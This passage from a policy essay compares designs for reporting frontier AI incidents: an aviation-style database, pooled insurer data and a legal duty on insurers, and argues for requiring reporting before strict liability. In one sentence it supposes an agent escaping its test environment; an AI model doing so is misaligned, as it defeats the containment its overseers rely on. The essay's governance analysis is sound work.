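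The idea has wide support. A July 2026 report by 37 authors, including people from AIUC, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, recommended a voluntary database at NIST. The Brussels think tank Bruegel has proposed a public EU registry. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, and several other groups have called for a national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists wants a voluntary hub that would also give whistleblowers a place to report concerns.

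Aviation's reporting system would be harder to apply to frontier AI. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots and air traffic controllers, so one report is hard to trace. A report about a frontier model's unusual ability might reveal the model's developer even if it named no one. Pilots also file their own reports, whereas a company's lawyers would review its report first. A system that accepted reports directly from engineers, and protected those engineers from dismissal, would be closer to aviation's.

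CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than cyber incidents, because an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that a model approved a fraudulent invoice. That is true of its example, but a report explaining how someone got a model to help with a biological weapon, or how an agent escaped its test environment, could guide attackers. The database would need a restricted section for such reports, open only to vetted developers, insurers and officials.

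The second design is a pool of insurers' claims and incident data. Insurers could set it up without Congress and let only contributors use it. The pool would also record what each incident cost, which NIST might never learn. However, it would contain only what developers told their insurers, and because there are so few policies for frontier developers, it would contain little for years. It would be more useful at first for businesses that use AI. If one mutual covered all the frontier developers, it would already hold all the insurance data, but it might not share it with anyone else.

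A law could instead require insurers to report incidents to a regulator. This would stop an insurer from suppressing findings to please a customer, as MetLife did. Florida already requires malpractice insurers to report closed claims to the state, which publishes them.

But developers might tell their insurers less if they knew the regulator would hear it too. In the earlier example, a developer saved $30 million in premiums by hiding a near miss. If reporting it also started an investigation that cost the developer $10 million, hiding it would save $40 million, and the threat of audits and a penalty, which cost $35 million, would no longer be enough to deter it. The law should therefore make the developer report the same event directly to the regulator, so that hiding it from the insurer would not keep it from the regulator unless the developer broke the law.

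| Design | What it would collect best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style database | Near misses and early warnings | Hard to keep a frontier developer anonymous |
| Pooled insurer data | The cost of routine losses | Few frontier policies, and little the developer hasn't reported |
| Duty on insurers to report | Incidents an insurer might suppress | Discourages developers from telling the insurer |

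The designs can work together because they serve different purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, which helps many organisations learn from each other, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government. An aviation-style database would provide information sharing, and a legal duty would provide incident reporting. If the two systems collected reports independently, an insurer could also compare them to estimate how many incidents were missing from both.

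### Reporting before liability

Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should require reporting before they increase AI companies' liability. If liability increased first, they expect insurers would sell more cover without the data needed to prevent harm, and would rely on lawyers and symbolic safeguards instead.

Schwarcz and Wolff base this on cyber insurance. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff say it could have done so 20 years earlier if officials had not assumed that companies and their insurers would collect the data. With that earlier data, insurers would know more about which defences work.

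The argument is strong for frequent losses but weaker for catastrophes, where useful data would have to come from near misses. California's law, which Schwarcz and Wolff praise, leaves out most near misses and gives insurers only a yearly summary of the rest. It would help insurers much more if it covered serious near misses and let insurers see the reports under strict confidentiality.

Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Having data does not by itself give anyone a reason to act on it. St. Paul opened its files because anaesthesia claims were costing it money, and a company that faces little liability has less reason to look for the causes of accidents.

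Developers can already be liable for negligence, so governments cannot introduce reporting before any liability exists, but they can choose whether to add strict liability before or after a reporting system is working. Developers have more reason to hide failed safeguards under negligence than under strict liability, so lawmakers who delay strict liability until they have good data may get worse data.
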